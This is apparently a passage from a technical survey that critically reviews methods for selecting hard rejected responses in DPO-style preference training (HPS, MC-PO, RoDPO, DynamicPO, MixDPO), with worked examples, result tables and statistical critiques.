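The worst case, however, is the rejected response that the current model scores highest, because it gives the largest loss. Robinson and colleagues tilted their draws by the model's own score, so a large tilt selects that response. HPS tilts the draws by reward, so a large tilt can select a different one. Suppose the current model gives the preferred response an implicit reward of 1.0 and the three rejected responses in the table 0.2, 0.9 and −0.3. A very large $\gamma$ selects the first rejected response, which has a DPO loss of 0.37, but the worst case is the second, which has a loss of 0.64.

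The proof does not account for this difference because it assumes that a response with a low model score also has a low reward. Deng and colleagues found only a weak correlation between reward gap and model margin, so the assumption is doubtful in practice.

Another theorem describes what the worst-case loss rewards. When $N$ is very large, the preferred response's own term in the denominator becomes negligible, and apart from a constant the loss is

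$$\max_{i \geq 2} u_i - u_1$$

Minimising this objective is the same as maximising the margin between the top response and the rejected response that the model scores highest. Training on it therefore means mining hard negatives by model margin, with a fixed positive.

The theorem concerns only the model's relative scores, though Zou and colleagues conclude that larger margins reduce harmful output. A margin can grow while both responses become less likely. For example, if training halves the preferred response's probability and cuts the rejected one's to a thirtieth, the difference between their log-ratios rises by 2.7. The limit also poorly describes the actual training runs, which started with $\gamma$ at −5, close to the best case.

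### Two bounds on the error

The paper's other main theoretical claim is that HPS needs less data than the full-ranking loss. Suppose the dataset has $M$ prompts with $n$ ranked responses each, and let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that produce the true rewards. Under assumptions that keep the rewards and their gradients bounded, Zou and colleagues derive these limits on the error of the fitted parameters, each of which holds with high probability:

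$$\lVert\theta_{\text{HPS}} - \theta^*\rVert \leq O\!\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{M}}\right), \qquad \lVert\theta_{\text{PL}} - \theta^*\rVert \leq O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\sqrt{M}}\right)$$

With 100 responses per prompt, $n^2$ is 100 times $n$. Since the error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$, the full-ranking loss would seem to need about 10,000 times as many prompts to reach the same error, ignoring constants.

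But these are only upper limits, so comparing them doesn't show which error is smaller. To show that HPS learns faster, Zou and colleagues would also need a lower limit on the error of the full-ranking loss that is above the upper limit for HPS.

The $n^2$ limit is probably far too pessimistic. It comes from *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, where Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) say that its dependence on the number of responses is likely loose. They had little reason to tighten it, because they assumed people rank only a few responses at a time, and they cite advice to compare no more than seven.

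Zhu and colleagues also studied a loss that splits each ranking into all its pairs and applies Bradley-Terry to each. Its upper limit is smaller than the full-ranking loss's and doesn't grow with the number of responses. Yet they show that, given enough data, the full-ranking loss is more accurate when the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, because it uses the exact probability of the ranking, while splitting treats overlapping pairs as if they were independent. If smaller upper limits did imply faster learning, training on all pairs would also beat HPS.

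There is also reason to expect the opposite of what Zou and colleagues claim, because HPS keeps only the first choice in each ranking. If the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, each later choice gives more information about the same scores, so discarding it can't reduce the error in the long run. The proof for HPS also assumes that the top response wins with exactly the probability given by the tilted loss, but tilting the draw changes the loss without changing how a judge ranks the responses. The safety argument is a better reason to drop the later terms.

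### The experiments

Zou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that could already follow instructions. They used two datasets, HH-RLHF (conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness) and PKU-SafeRLHF (single questions about safety). Each prompt came with two responses that people had compared. Zou and colleagues generated 100 more for each prompt with a related model and scored them with a reward model.

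The experiments compared HPS with the full-ranking loss and with ordinary pairs chosen by the max-min rule, which matches the highest-reward response with the lowest. All methods trained for two epochs with $\beta = 0.1$, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. The table gives the results for DPO on HH-RLHF, except that the human scores cover prompts from both datasets.

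| Measure | Starting model | Ordinary pairs | Full rankings | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit margin | – | 0.349 | −0.795 | 2.723 |
| Reward from a second reward model | 0.425 | 0.431 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| Human quality score (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 3.82 | 3.69 | 3.93 |
| Training time in hours | – | 62.8 | 168.4 | 64.4 |

The largest gain by far is in the implicit margin, which the loss directly trains the model to increase. The reported figures are differences in log-ratios before multiplication by $\beta$. After multiplication, the margins are 0.27 for HPS and 0.035 for ordinary pairs, which imply that the model prefers the right response with probability 57% and 51%, respectively. Zou and colleagues also report a gain of 442.51% over full rankings, but this percentage means little because the starting figure is negative.

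A larger margin didn't bring a higher reward. When Zou and colleagues raised the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 100, the HPS margin rose from 0.600 to 2.723, while the reward went from 0.431 to 0.430. With ordinary pairs, the margin rose from 0.166 to 0.349, again with almost no change in reward.

The advantage in margin also depends heavily on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Ordinary pairs | HPS |
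|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.349 | 2.723 |
| 0.25 | −0.206 | −0.146 |
| 0.5 | −0.239 | −0.228 |
| 0.75 | −0.264 | −0.242 |
| 1 | −0.308 | −0.316 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, HPS also moved the model further from its reference than ordinary pairs did. On preferred responses, the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, was 11.8 for HPS and 8.5 for ordinary pairs. Part of the difference in margin may come from larger updates, which a developer could also get from ordinary pairs with a higher learning rate or more training. A fair test would compare the two methods at the same distance from the reference.

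Zou and colleagues repeated the HH-RLHF comparison with four other preference losses. HPS produced a larger margin than ordinary pairs with all four, but by only 0.01 to 0.88, compared with 2.37 for DPO. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the DPO margins were −5.36 with HPS and −5.44 with ordinary pairs. The reward there was 0.407 with HPS, barely above the starting model's 0.406, and 0.417 with ordinary pairs.

The PKU-SafeRLHF margins are also odd because models trained on that dataset had negative margins on its test set, while models trained on HH-RLHF had positive ones, 5.73 with HPS and 1.35 with ordinary pairs. Something in the PKU-SafeRLHF training data apparently pushed models away from the test labels, and HPS did little to correct it.

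### Judgements of the text

The best evidence for HPS comes from direct comparisons of responses. Zou and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model grade them for correctness, helpfulness, safety and clarity. On HH-RLHF, HPS beat ordinary pairs on 58.7% of prompts, lost on 13.6% and tied on the rest. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it won 56.1% and lost 11.2%. These large differences are hard to reconcile with the nearly identical rewards on HH-RLHF.

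The second reward model may have been too insensitive. It gave the models trained on HH-RLHF average scores of only 0.424 to 0.432 on that dataset, so it might have missed a real improvement, although models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored as high as 0.449 on the same test. Another possibility is that the evaluation favoured variety, because Zou and colleagues sampled five responses per method and reported the highest-scoring one on each measure. If HPS made the answers more varied, the best of five could improve while the typical answer stayed the same, which would not help a user who sees only one answer.

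The human scores agree with the Qwen comparison, but the study was small. Twenty people rated responses to 30 prompts, and HPS scored 0.11 points higher than ordinary pairs. Zou and colleagues give no error range. If the difference between the methods had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across prompts, the standard error would be 0.09, and a gap of 0.11 could easily be chance.

Neither study measures safety separately. The raters and the Qwen model assessed it along with other qualities, and Zou and colleagues report only combined scores. Counting harmful answers would have tested their main claim more directly.

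### The saving in time

Training with HPS took 62% less time than training on full rankings, but about 3% more than training on ordinary pairs. HPS saves time by processing two responses per prompt instead of a whole ranking, as any pairwise method does. These training times exclude generating and scoring 100 responses per prompt.

The reported training time for full rankings is surprisingly low. Zou and colleagues note that the computation for that loss grows in proportion to the number of responses, so 100 responses should take about 50 times as long as two. The reported ratio is 2.7, which suggests that the timed runs used much shorter rankings. They also present the shorter training time of their method as support for their theorem on data efficiency, but that theorem concerns how many prompts a method needs, and every method here trained for the same number of epochs.

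### Missing comparisons

The appendix reports tests of different numbers of responses and values of $\beta$, but not of $\gamma$, so it is impossible to say why HPS did better than ordinary pairs. The benefit could come from hard rejected responses, from training on easy ones before hard ones, or from variety, since ordinary pairs use the same worst response in both epochs while HPS usually draws two different ones. A run with $\gamma$ fixed at zero would show how much variety alone contributes, and a run with $\gamma$ fixed at 5, which would also take no longer to train, would show whether the easy start helps.

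Zou and colleagues also don't repeat training with different random seeds. They report error ranges only for training times, so the smaller differences in margin and reward may be noise.

The experiments also do not test the effect of errors in the reward model, which matter far more for HPS than for its baseline. Suppose the true quality of the 100 responses follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The response with the second-highest reward is then truly better than the top one roughly 30% of the time, while the response with the lowest reward almost never is. Ordinary pairs would have nearly perfect labels, but the hardest draws would often train the model in the wrong direction. The schedule delays this problem, but it puts the hardest draws at the end of training, when no later updates can correct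 the errors they cause.

Zou and colleagues accept some of this risk for the sake of safety. They assume that the top response is harmless but can't guarantee that any other is, so they would rather reject a good answer than encourage a bad one. For prompts with several valid answers, they propose adding a second HPS loss that treats the second-ranked response as the positive. In their formulas, however, the first loss still counts that response as rejected, so the two losses would push it in opposite directions. They report no experiments with this extension.

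## Choosing rejected responses by the model's own score

HPS measures hardness with a fixed reward model. In *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead use the implicit reward of the model being trained. Their method, MC-PO (Monte-Carlo-based preference optimization), keeps one preferred response per prompt and selects only the rejected one, as HPS does.

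### Rejected responses as samples

The derivation starts from a probability distribution over every possible response to a prompt:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\,e^{u_\theta(y \mid x)}}{Z_\theta(x)}, \qquad Z_\theta(x) = \sum_{y'} \mu(y' \mid x)\,e^{u_\theta(y' \mid x)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the source of candidate responses, and the normalizing constant $Z_\theta(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Fitting this distribution to a good response $y_0$ means minimising $-\log p_\theta(y_0 \mid x)$, which has the gradient

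$$-\nabla_\theta u_\theta(y_0 \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta u_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

A step against this gradient raises the score of the good response and lowers the scores of all responses in proportion to their probability under $p_\theta$. The gradient includes an average over every possible text, which is infeasible to compute. Contrastive divergence, a method from 2002, replaces this average with samples from a short random walk that starts at the training example. Chen and colleagues take a single step of the walk, which gives the contrastive loss again, with $y_0$ as the positive and candidates from $\mu$ as the negatives. If there is only one candidate, it gives the DPO loss.

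A rejected response can therefore be seen as a sample for estimating how $Z_\theta$ changes. The most useful samples are responses that are likely under $p_\theta$, and these tend to be the ones the model scores highly, which is the theoretical case for hard negatives.

Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient estimate is unbiased if the candidates come from $p_\theta$ itself, but their main experiments use stored responses written by other models, so the proof does not directly apply to them. The method's formula also matches DPO's, but the two have different goals. If $\mu$ is the reference model, fitting $p_\theta$ to the best model of the penalised problem would set the implicit reward to $r/\beta$, up to a constant, whereas DPO sets it to $r$, which is ten times smaller when $\beta = 0.1$.

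### The algorithm

For each prompt, MC-PO works as follows:

1. Take the preferred response $y_0$ and the stored rejected candidates.
2. Compute each response's implicit reward $u_i$ with the current model.
3. Turn the rewards into probabilities, $w_i = e^{u_i} / \sum_j e^{u_j}$.
4. Draw one response at random with these probabilities.
5. Train on $y_0$ against the drawn response with the DPO loss.

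The published probabilities in step 3 include $y_0$, the preferred response. If the draw returned $y_0$, the two responses in the pair would be identical and the pair would have no gradient. Chen and colleagues call the drawn response rejected, so they presumably exclude $y_0$ from the draw.

The group from the worked example has four rejected responses, with implicit rewards of 0.8, 0.1, −0.9 and −1.6. The table gives each one's share of the total downward push, which shows how strongly the method favours hard responses. The calculation uses the preferred response with a reward of 1.2 and leaves it out of the draw.

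| Implicit reward | Random pair, DPO | Contrastive loss on all four | MC-PO | Hardest only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 49% | 56% | 73% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 28% | 23% | 0% |
| −0.9 | 13% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| −1.6 | 7% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Average total push | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

MC-PO draws hard responses more often, and the DPO loss then gives them a larger gradient weight. Because hardness counts twice, MC-PO favors hard responses more than the contrastive loss it is meant to approximate does, and so is closer to strict mining.

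MC-PO favors hard responses only weakly early in training. It starts by drawing uniformly at random, because all implicit rewards are still zero. Later, how strongly it favors them depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response whose log-ratio is 5 higher than another's is only 1.65 times as likely to be drawn, whereas strict mining would always choose it over the other.

### Results on text responses

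Chen and colleagues trained two 7- to 8-billion-parameter models on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt from different language models. The top-ranked response was always the preferred one. They also trained the already extensively instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own responses. It generated six responses per prompt, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model picked the winner through a series of pairwise comparisons.

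The ten baselines were DPO and nine other preference losses, all with randomly drawn rejected responses, so the comparison with DPO isolates the effect of the selection rule. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on two sets of open-ended questions, judged by a Mistral model, with standard deviations over three random seeds.

| Model | Test | DPO | Best other baseline | MC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
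| Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.1 (±6.8) | 24.3 | 30.9 (±0.9) |
| Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard | 42.0 (±11.9) | 49.7 | 52.8 (±2.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 33.7 (±2.5) | 33.7 | 35.8 (±0.3) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arena-Hard | 60.3 (±2.1) | 60.7 | 63.8 (±0.8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 64.2 (±1.0) | 65.3 | 66.9 (±0.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 75.9 (±0.8) | 77.9 | 76.7 (±0.2) |

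MC-PO came first in five of the six comparisons. Its largest gains over DPO, 5.8 and 10.7 points on Mistral, are also the least certain because the DPO runs varied so much between seeds. The paper's text gives these gains as 4.5 and 9 points, which doesn't match its table. The gains on the Llama models are smaller, between 0.8 and 3.5 points, but the runs were more consistent. Chen and colleagues suggest that the instruction-tuned model gained less on Arena-Hard and elsewhere because its own six responses were too similar for selection to matter much.

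Hard selection helped more when each update used more rejected responses. Using three rejected responses instead of one raised MC-PO's score from 35.8 to 37.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 63.8 to 66.2 on Arena-Hard, while random selection gained less than a point on each. Running DPO on the preferred response against every candidate took four times as long and scored only 34.2 and 59.6.

In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that MC-PO added about 30% to the training time. The pass counts in the worked example would suggest a larger increase, since scoring five candidates takes five forward passes and training on a pair takes the equivalent of about six. They also removed the second-ranked response from every Nectar prompt to reduce noise in the pairs. This removed the most likely false negative before MC-PO could select it, so the Nectar results are for hard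 selection with a filter.

The earlier version also tests an online variant, which generates new responses from the current model for each third of training. On the instruction-tuned Llama, this variant scored 77.71 on Arena-Hard, while online DPO with random rejected responses scored 73.28, so hard selection added 4.4 points. Both methods have a reported score of 72.63 on AlpacaEval 2, so either hard selection made no difference there or one of the scores is a copying error.

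### Candidates with two words swapped

To test robustness, Chen and colleagues copied each preferred response, switched two of its tokens (words or parts of words), and added the copy to the rejected candidates. Earlier research had found that training with DPO on such nearly identical pairs can make the preferred response less likely.

| Selection of rejected response | AlpacaEval 2, clean | AlpacaEval 2, with copies | Arena-Hard, clean | Arena-Hard, with copies |
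|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the damaged copy | – | 1.1 | – | 3.2 |
| Random | 33.7 | 23.6 | 60.3 | 50.5 |
| MC-PO | 35.8 | 29.0 | 63.8 | 58.1 |

The damaged copies lowered MC-PO's scores by 6.9 and 5.7 points on the two tests, compared with about 10 points on each for random selection. MC-PO was more robust than DPO but still clearly affected. Chen and colleagues attribute the robustness to sampling by log-probability, which they say avoids the damaged copies. But the algorithm samples by the log-ratio to the reference model, and garbled text is unlikely under both models. The copies would be sampled less often only after training had lowered their probability relative to the reference, which might take several bad updates.

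The test also provides little evidence about mining's main weakness, which is selecting false negatives, or good answers labeled as rejected. The damaged copies are worse than the originals, so their labels are correct, and Chen and colleagues did not add any good answers to the rejected candidates. MC-PO would probably select false negatives more often than random sampling would, because the model is likely to score them highly.

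### The single hardest or one of several

Chen and colleagues compared MC-PO with two variants, one that always takes the highest-scoring rejected response and one that always takes the lowest. They say MC-PO's sampling worked best, but they show the results only as a chart and also say that sampling and the highest-scoring rule both did best with five candidates. The lowest-scoring rule gave poor and variable results.

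They then removed the rejected responses one rank at a time, starting with the best. Sampling and the highest-scoring rule both got worse. With one candidate left, every rule pairs the best response with the worst, as the max-min rule does. This suggests that fairly good rejected responses are more useful than very bad ones, though the number of candidates fell along with their quality.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this comparison for recommendation models in *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE*. They train a network to predict a shopper's next item from their history and from product pictures and descriptions. The preferred "response" is the item that came next, and the rejected one is another item in the catalogue. Their method, RoDPO, picks the rejected item uniformly at random from the 50 incorrect items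 that the current model scores highest.

They report normalized discounted cumulative gain over the top five items (NDCG@5). For each user, the score depends on the rank of the one correct item:

$$\text{NDCG@5} = \begin{cases} 1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1) & \text{if rank} \leq 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The correct item scores 1 if it ranks first, 0.63 if second, 0.50 if third, 0.43 if fourth and 0.39 if fifth. The final score is the average over users. An average of 0.052 means that the correct item reached the top five for between 5% and 13% of users, depending on how high it ranked.

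| Rejected item, Amazon Toys and Games | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 0.0495 |
| Random | 0.0491 |
| Top-scored | 0.0497 |
| Random draw from the top 50 | 0.0521 |

DPO helped only when the rejected item came from the top 50. Sampling from this pool beat always taking the top-scored item by 4.8%. The evidence is thin because Huang and colleagues report one score per method on one dataset, without repeated runs. With 19,412 test users, the choice of users alone gives each score a standard error of about 0.001 to 0.0016. Comparisons between methods are more precise than that because the methods share the same users, but they still don't account for variation between training runs. The score without DPO is identical to that of HM4SR, the strongest rival system, so it may not come from the same network as the scores with DPO.

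Huang and colleagues blame false negatives for the weak result with top-scored items. A shopper may never have seen an item they didn't buy, and the unbought item the model scores highest is a likely future purchase. Always taking the top item would repeatedly lower the score of the same good recommendation, whereas sampling would pick it only about once in 50 draws.

They support this with two indirect observations. The first is that performance peaked at a pool of 50 and was lower at 10, 20 and 100, which fits the explanation. But a larger pool also exposes the model to more varied items, which could help even if every label were right. The second is a plot of the model's scores before DPO, in which hard rejected items outscored the correct ones. That would happen even without false negatives, because they chose the rejected items for their high scores and the correct item was rarely ranked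 first.

A more direct test would use the shoppers' later purchases, which the dataset records. Huang and colleagues could have counted how often shoppers went on to buy the top-scored item and compared that with the rate for the other 49. If the rates were similar, sampling would spread the false negatives over more items without reducing their number.

Variety also seems to matter for images. In *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) train models to give an answer a higher probability with the right picture than with three wrong ones. A 3-billion-parameter model hallucinated on 19.8% of test questions after training with wrong pictures chosen for similarity to the right one, and on 13.5% when the selection method also favoured differences between the wrong pictures. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were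 12.5% and 11.5%, a difference of one question out of 96. Difficulty here was measured by visual similarity to the right picture, not by the model's own score.

### More rejected items, worse recommendations

Some recommenders are language models that read a user's history as text and score the titles of possible next items. Since a catalogue contains thousands of items that the user didn't choose, developers often train against many at once. DMPO, one such method, averages their implicit rewards inside the DPO loss:

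$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(u(y_w) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} u(y_{l,i})\Big)$$

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Post Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, found that this can reduce accuracy. On LastFM, a music dataset, their model had to pick the right item from 21 options. It was correct 62.2% of the time after training with one rejected item, 63.3% with three and 58.5% with 15, although the training loss kept falling.

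Because the loss uses the average rejected reward, it can fall while the ranking gets worse. In the same group as before, the preferred reward is 1.2 and the rejected rewards are 0.8, 0.1, −0.9 and −1.6, so the rejected average is −0.4 and the loss is 0.18. If an update lowers the easiest item from −1.6 to −3.6 but raises the hardest from 0.8 to 1.4, the average falls to −0.75 and the loss to 0.13, although the model now ranks a wrong item first. All the rejected items also get the same gradient weight, so the many easy ones dominate the update. During DMPO training, Hu and colleagues saw the share of rejected items that the model scored above the correct one rise from 6.3% to 7.6%.

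Their remedy, DynamicPO, selects the rejected items in two stages, using each item's log-likelihood under the current model:

1. If any rejected items have a higher log-likelihood than the preferred item, train on all of those and no others.
2. If there are none, sort the rejected items into three clusters by log-likelihood with k-means, a standard grouping algorithm, and train on the highest cluster.

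Suppose the preferred item has a log-likelihood of −8 and the rejected ones have −8.4, −8.9, −12.1, −12.8 and −19. None outscores the preferred item, so the rule selects the two at −8.4 and −8.9. If one rejected item were at −7, the rule would select only that one. On average, the rule selected 3.4 of 15 items. DynamicPO also adjusts $\beta$ for each selected item, lowering it by up to half for the hardest ones. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

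| Rejected items used in each update | LastFM | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 (DMPO) | 58.48 | 53.49 |
| Top 2 | 64.52 | 65.61 |
| Top 3 | 64.92 | 66.45 |
| Top 4 | 64.76 | 65.94 |
| DynamicPO selection, fixed $\beta$ | 65.93 | 66.78 |
| Full DynamicPO | 66.61 | 67.28 |

Most of the improvement comes from dropping the easy items. Keeping only the top three closes 79% of the gap between DMPO and full DynamicPO on LastFM and 94% on Goodreads, a dataset of book ratings. The remaining differences may be noise. LastFM has 1,220 user histories, about 122 of them for testing, so each score has a standard error of around four points. Goodreads has about 600 test histories, which gives a standard error of around two points.

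S-DPO, which uses the contrastive loss instead of averaging over rejected items, kept improving on LastFM as the number of rejected items grew, from 63.9% with one to 67.5% with 19. Its softmax already gives hard items more weight, and adding DynamicPO raised accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.7 points across three datasets. DynamicPO therefore seems mainly to fix a flaw in losses that average over rejected items.

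### From catalogue items to text responses

MC-PO was tested on text responses, while RoDPO and DynamicPO were tested on catalogue items, but the arithmetic behind DMPO's collapse applies to both. When a single loss averages over many rejected responses, it could fall even as the model does worse on the hardest one.

The advice to sample from the top 50 is harder to transfer. In a catalogue of 11,924 toys, the top 50 are the hardest 0.4%. If a prompt has only five rejected responses, drawing at random from all of them would mean no mining. The developer would have to choose between the top two or three, or use soft probabilities as MC-PO does.

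False negatives also arise differently. Nobody has judged most of the unbought items in a catalogue, whereas a person or a program has at least compared or scored a rejected response. Reported label noise in preference data is 20–40%, so Huang and colleagues go too far when they describe rejected responses in language-model training as strictly incorrect. But the labels still give some evidence of quality, so avoiding the top-scored candidate may help less than it does with catalogue items.

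The two recommendation methods also rank items by the model's raw score rather than the implicit reward, which works for short titles. But the total log-likelihood of a full response usually falls with each extra word, so DynamicPO's rule would tend to select short responses rather than confusable ones. Hu and colleagues leave text alignment to future work and note that it would need its own definition of a response near the boundary.

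DynamicPO's first stage trains only on misranked pairs, which the semi-hard rule from face recognition avoids. Training only on these pairs would be riskier with noisy text labels.

### A statistical test for close rejections

One safeguard is to require evidence that a hard rejected option is worse. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the task of rewriting web pages so that AI search engines cite them more. It trains a small language model to choose the best combination of 15 rewriting strategies, such as adding statistics or cutting filler, for each page.

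For each page, a search procedure tries up to 50 combinations. It rewrites the page once per combination, runs the search engine five times, and records the mean citation score $\mu$ and its standard error $\text{SE}$. The training pair is then selected as follows:

1. Take the combination with the highest mean as the preferred option.
2. Compare it with the unedited page. If it isn't significantly better, discard the page.
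3. Keep every other combination that is significantly worse than the preferred one, which requires

$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{preferred}} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{preferred}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{other}}^2}} > 1.860$$

4. Among those, take the one that differs from the preferred option in the fewest strategies. If there is a tie, take the one with the smallest $t$.

Suppose the preferred combination has a mean of 32 and a standard error of 1.0. The other numbers in this example are also invented.

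| Option | Strategies changed | Mean | Standard error | $t$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30.5 | 1.2 | 0.96 | Not significantly worse |
| B | 2 | 28 | 1.1 | 2.69 | Selected |
| C | 2 | 25 | 1.3 | 4.27 | Passes, but less close in score |
| D | 6 | 20 | 1.0 | 8.49 | Passes, but too different |

The test skips A, because its lower score could easily be chance, and selects B, whereas ordinary mining by similarity would select A. The procedure produced 6,062 pairs from a training set of 7,998 queries, so it apparently discarded about a quarter of the queries.

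The threshold of 1.860 is the usual one-sided 5% cut-off for two groups of five measurements with equal variance, but the real error rate is probably higher. The preferred option has the highest of up to 50 noisy means, so luck has probably inflated its score. If all 50 options were equally good, the highest mean would be about 2.2 standard errors too high, and roughly a third of the other options would appear significantly worse. Running the search engine again on the preferred option before testing would remove this bias.

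Sourirajan and colleagues did not compare their rule with random rejected options or with mining that skips the test, so the rule's benefit is unknown. Preference training raised the final citation score from 29.27 to 32.62 when the training examples included written reasoning. Without reasoning, the score barely changed (from 24.12 to 23.92), which they attribute to how little the paired lists of strategies differed.

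A developer could use the same test with hard-pair mining on text. They would score each response with several independent judges, because a single reward model that misjudges a response will usually make the same mistake every time. They would then rank the rejected responses by implicit reward and take the highest-ranked one that is significantly worse than the preferred response. In the leap-year example, response D ("It depends on the calendar, but usually 366") would probably divide the judges and fail the test, leaving response C, which is simply wrong.

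## Close pairs or far pairs: experiments on the reward gap

A significance test discards a hard rejected response when its score is too close to the preferred one's. Several studies find more broadly that pairs with a small reward gap make poor training data. These results don't necessarily count against hard-pair mining, because the model in training may easily rank a pair that the outside judge scores closely, and may misrank a pair to which the judge gives a large gap.

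### DPO on closely rated pairs

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the gap with UltraFeedback's ratings, which come from language models. In about half of the dataset's 61,000 pairs, the ratings differ by less than 1.5 points. Pang and colleagues split the dataset into three groups by gap size, drew 5,000 random pairs from each, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on each sample using ordinary DPO. The raw and length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 both fell as the gap narrowed, though the paper shows the size of the fall only in a chart. Training loss also fell more slowly on close pairs, and the model margins stayed smaller.

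The model could be learning slowly because close pairs are difficult or because many of them are mislabelled. When two responses are almost equally good, a small rating error reverses the label, and contradictory labels push the model in opposite directions. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because nobody relabelled the close pairs.

Pang and colleagues blame likelihood displacement, in which DPO widens the margin while making both responses less probable. They think subtle differences between nearly identical responses cause this displacement. But responses with close ratings aren't necessarily similar texts. In their data, pairs with closer ratings tended to have embeddings farther apart, which they call counter-intuitive and attribute to the embedding model.

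They also tried three modified losses meant to prevent displacement, which reached length-adjusted win rates of 4.3% to 4.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. Unless the modified losses were badly tuned, displacement is probably not the main problem with close pairs.

A smaller test used pairs whose two responses had identical ratings, so the label carried no information about quality. Training on 2,000 such pairs lowered the Llama model's length-adjusted win rate from 3.7% to 2.7% when both responses were good and to 2.9% when both were bad. The same training raised a Mistral model's rate from 2.4% to 4.2% with good pairs and to 3.3% with bad pairs. Training on a small number of tied pairs therefore helped the models little but did no great damage.

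### Imitating the preferred response

Instead of discarding close pairs, Pang and colleagues train on them with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce a given response token by token. Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from the widest gap to the narrowest and changes the loss when the gap falls below a threshold $\tau$. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the ratings of the preferred and rejected responses, the loss for a pair is

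$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mix}} = \begin{cases} \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} & \text{if } s_w - s_l \geq \tau \\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{T}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) & \text{if } s_w - s_l < \tau \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the preferred response. The second line ignores the rejected response, so it doesn't matter much if the label is backwards: the model then imitates a response that is only slightly worse. At $\tau = 0.5$, the imitation stage covers 7,387 pairs.

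The table gives win rates in per cent, and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. GPT-4.1 judged all the answers.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.7 | 10.2 | 3.9 | 4.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 | 6.17 |
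| Mistral 7B | None | 2.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.53 |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 5.1 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 5.14 |
| Mistral 7B | MixDPO | 7.7 | 6.7 | 10.2 | 5.55 |

Pang and colleagues say that MixDPO consistently beats the alternatives, but on Arena-Hard the Llama version scored 3.8 points lower than ordinary DPO. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is also far above its length-adjusted one, which usually means part of the gain comes from longer answers. The DPO models were public releases from another group, whereas Pang and colleagues chose the learning rate for MixDPO themselves, so the comparison somewhat favours their method.

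A fairer comparison keeps the first stage fixed. One model was trained with DPO on the wider-gap pairs in sorted order, and then training either continued with DPO on the close pairs, switched to imitation on them, or stopped. Switching to imitation gave a clearly better length-adjusted win rate than stopping, but a slightly lower raw win rate. So the close pairs contained something useful, possibly just examples of shorter answers.

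The other ablations, all on the Llama model, limit how far the case against close pairs extends.

| Pairs trained by imitation | Length-adjusted | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO, random order) | 9.37 | 16.77 |
| Gap below 0.5 (7,387 pairs) | 14.42 | 36.65 |
| Gap below 1 (18,653 pairs) | 6.48 | 25.47 |
| Gap below 1.5 (30,653 pairs) | 3.80 | 2.61 |
| Second-closest tenth, with DPO on the closest tenth | 8.72 | 30.31 |
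| All preferred responses, no DPO | 0.27 | 1.74 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 cut the length-adjusted win rate by more than half, and raising it to 1.5 left the model's raw win rate lower than before training. Pairs with gaps between 0.5 and 1.5 are still fairly close, yet they helped more under DPO than under imitation. Only the closest tenth or so of pairs seems to be unsuitable for DPO.

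Pang and colleagues present the swap in the fifth row as a test of robustness to rating errors. The swap also supports their main claim better than most of their other results. Both versions of MixDPO use about the same number of pairs in each stage, but using the closest tenth of pairs for DPO and the next tenth for imitation lowered the score by 5.7 points. The benchmark's standard error is about one point, although that excludes variation between training runs.

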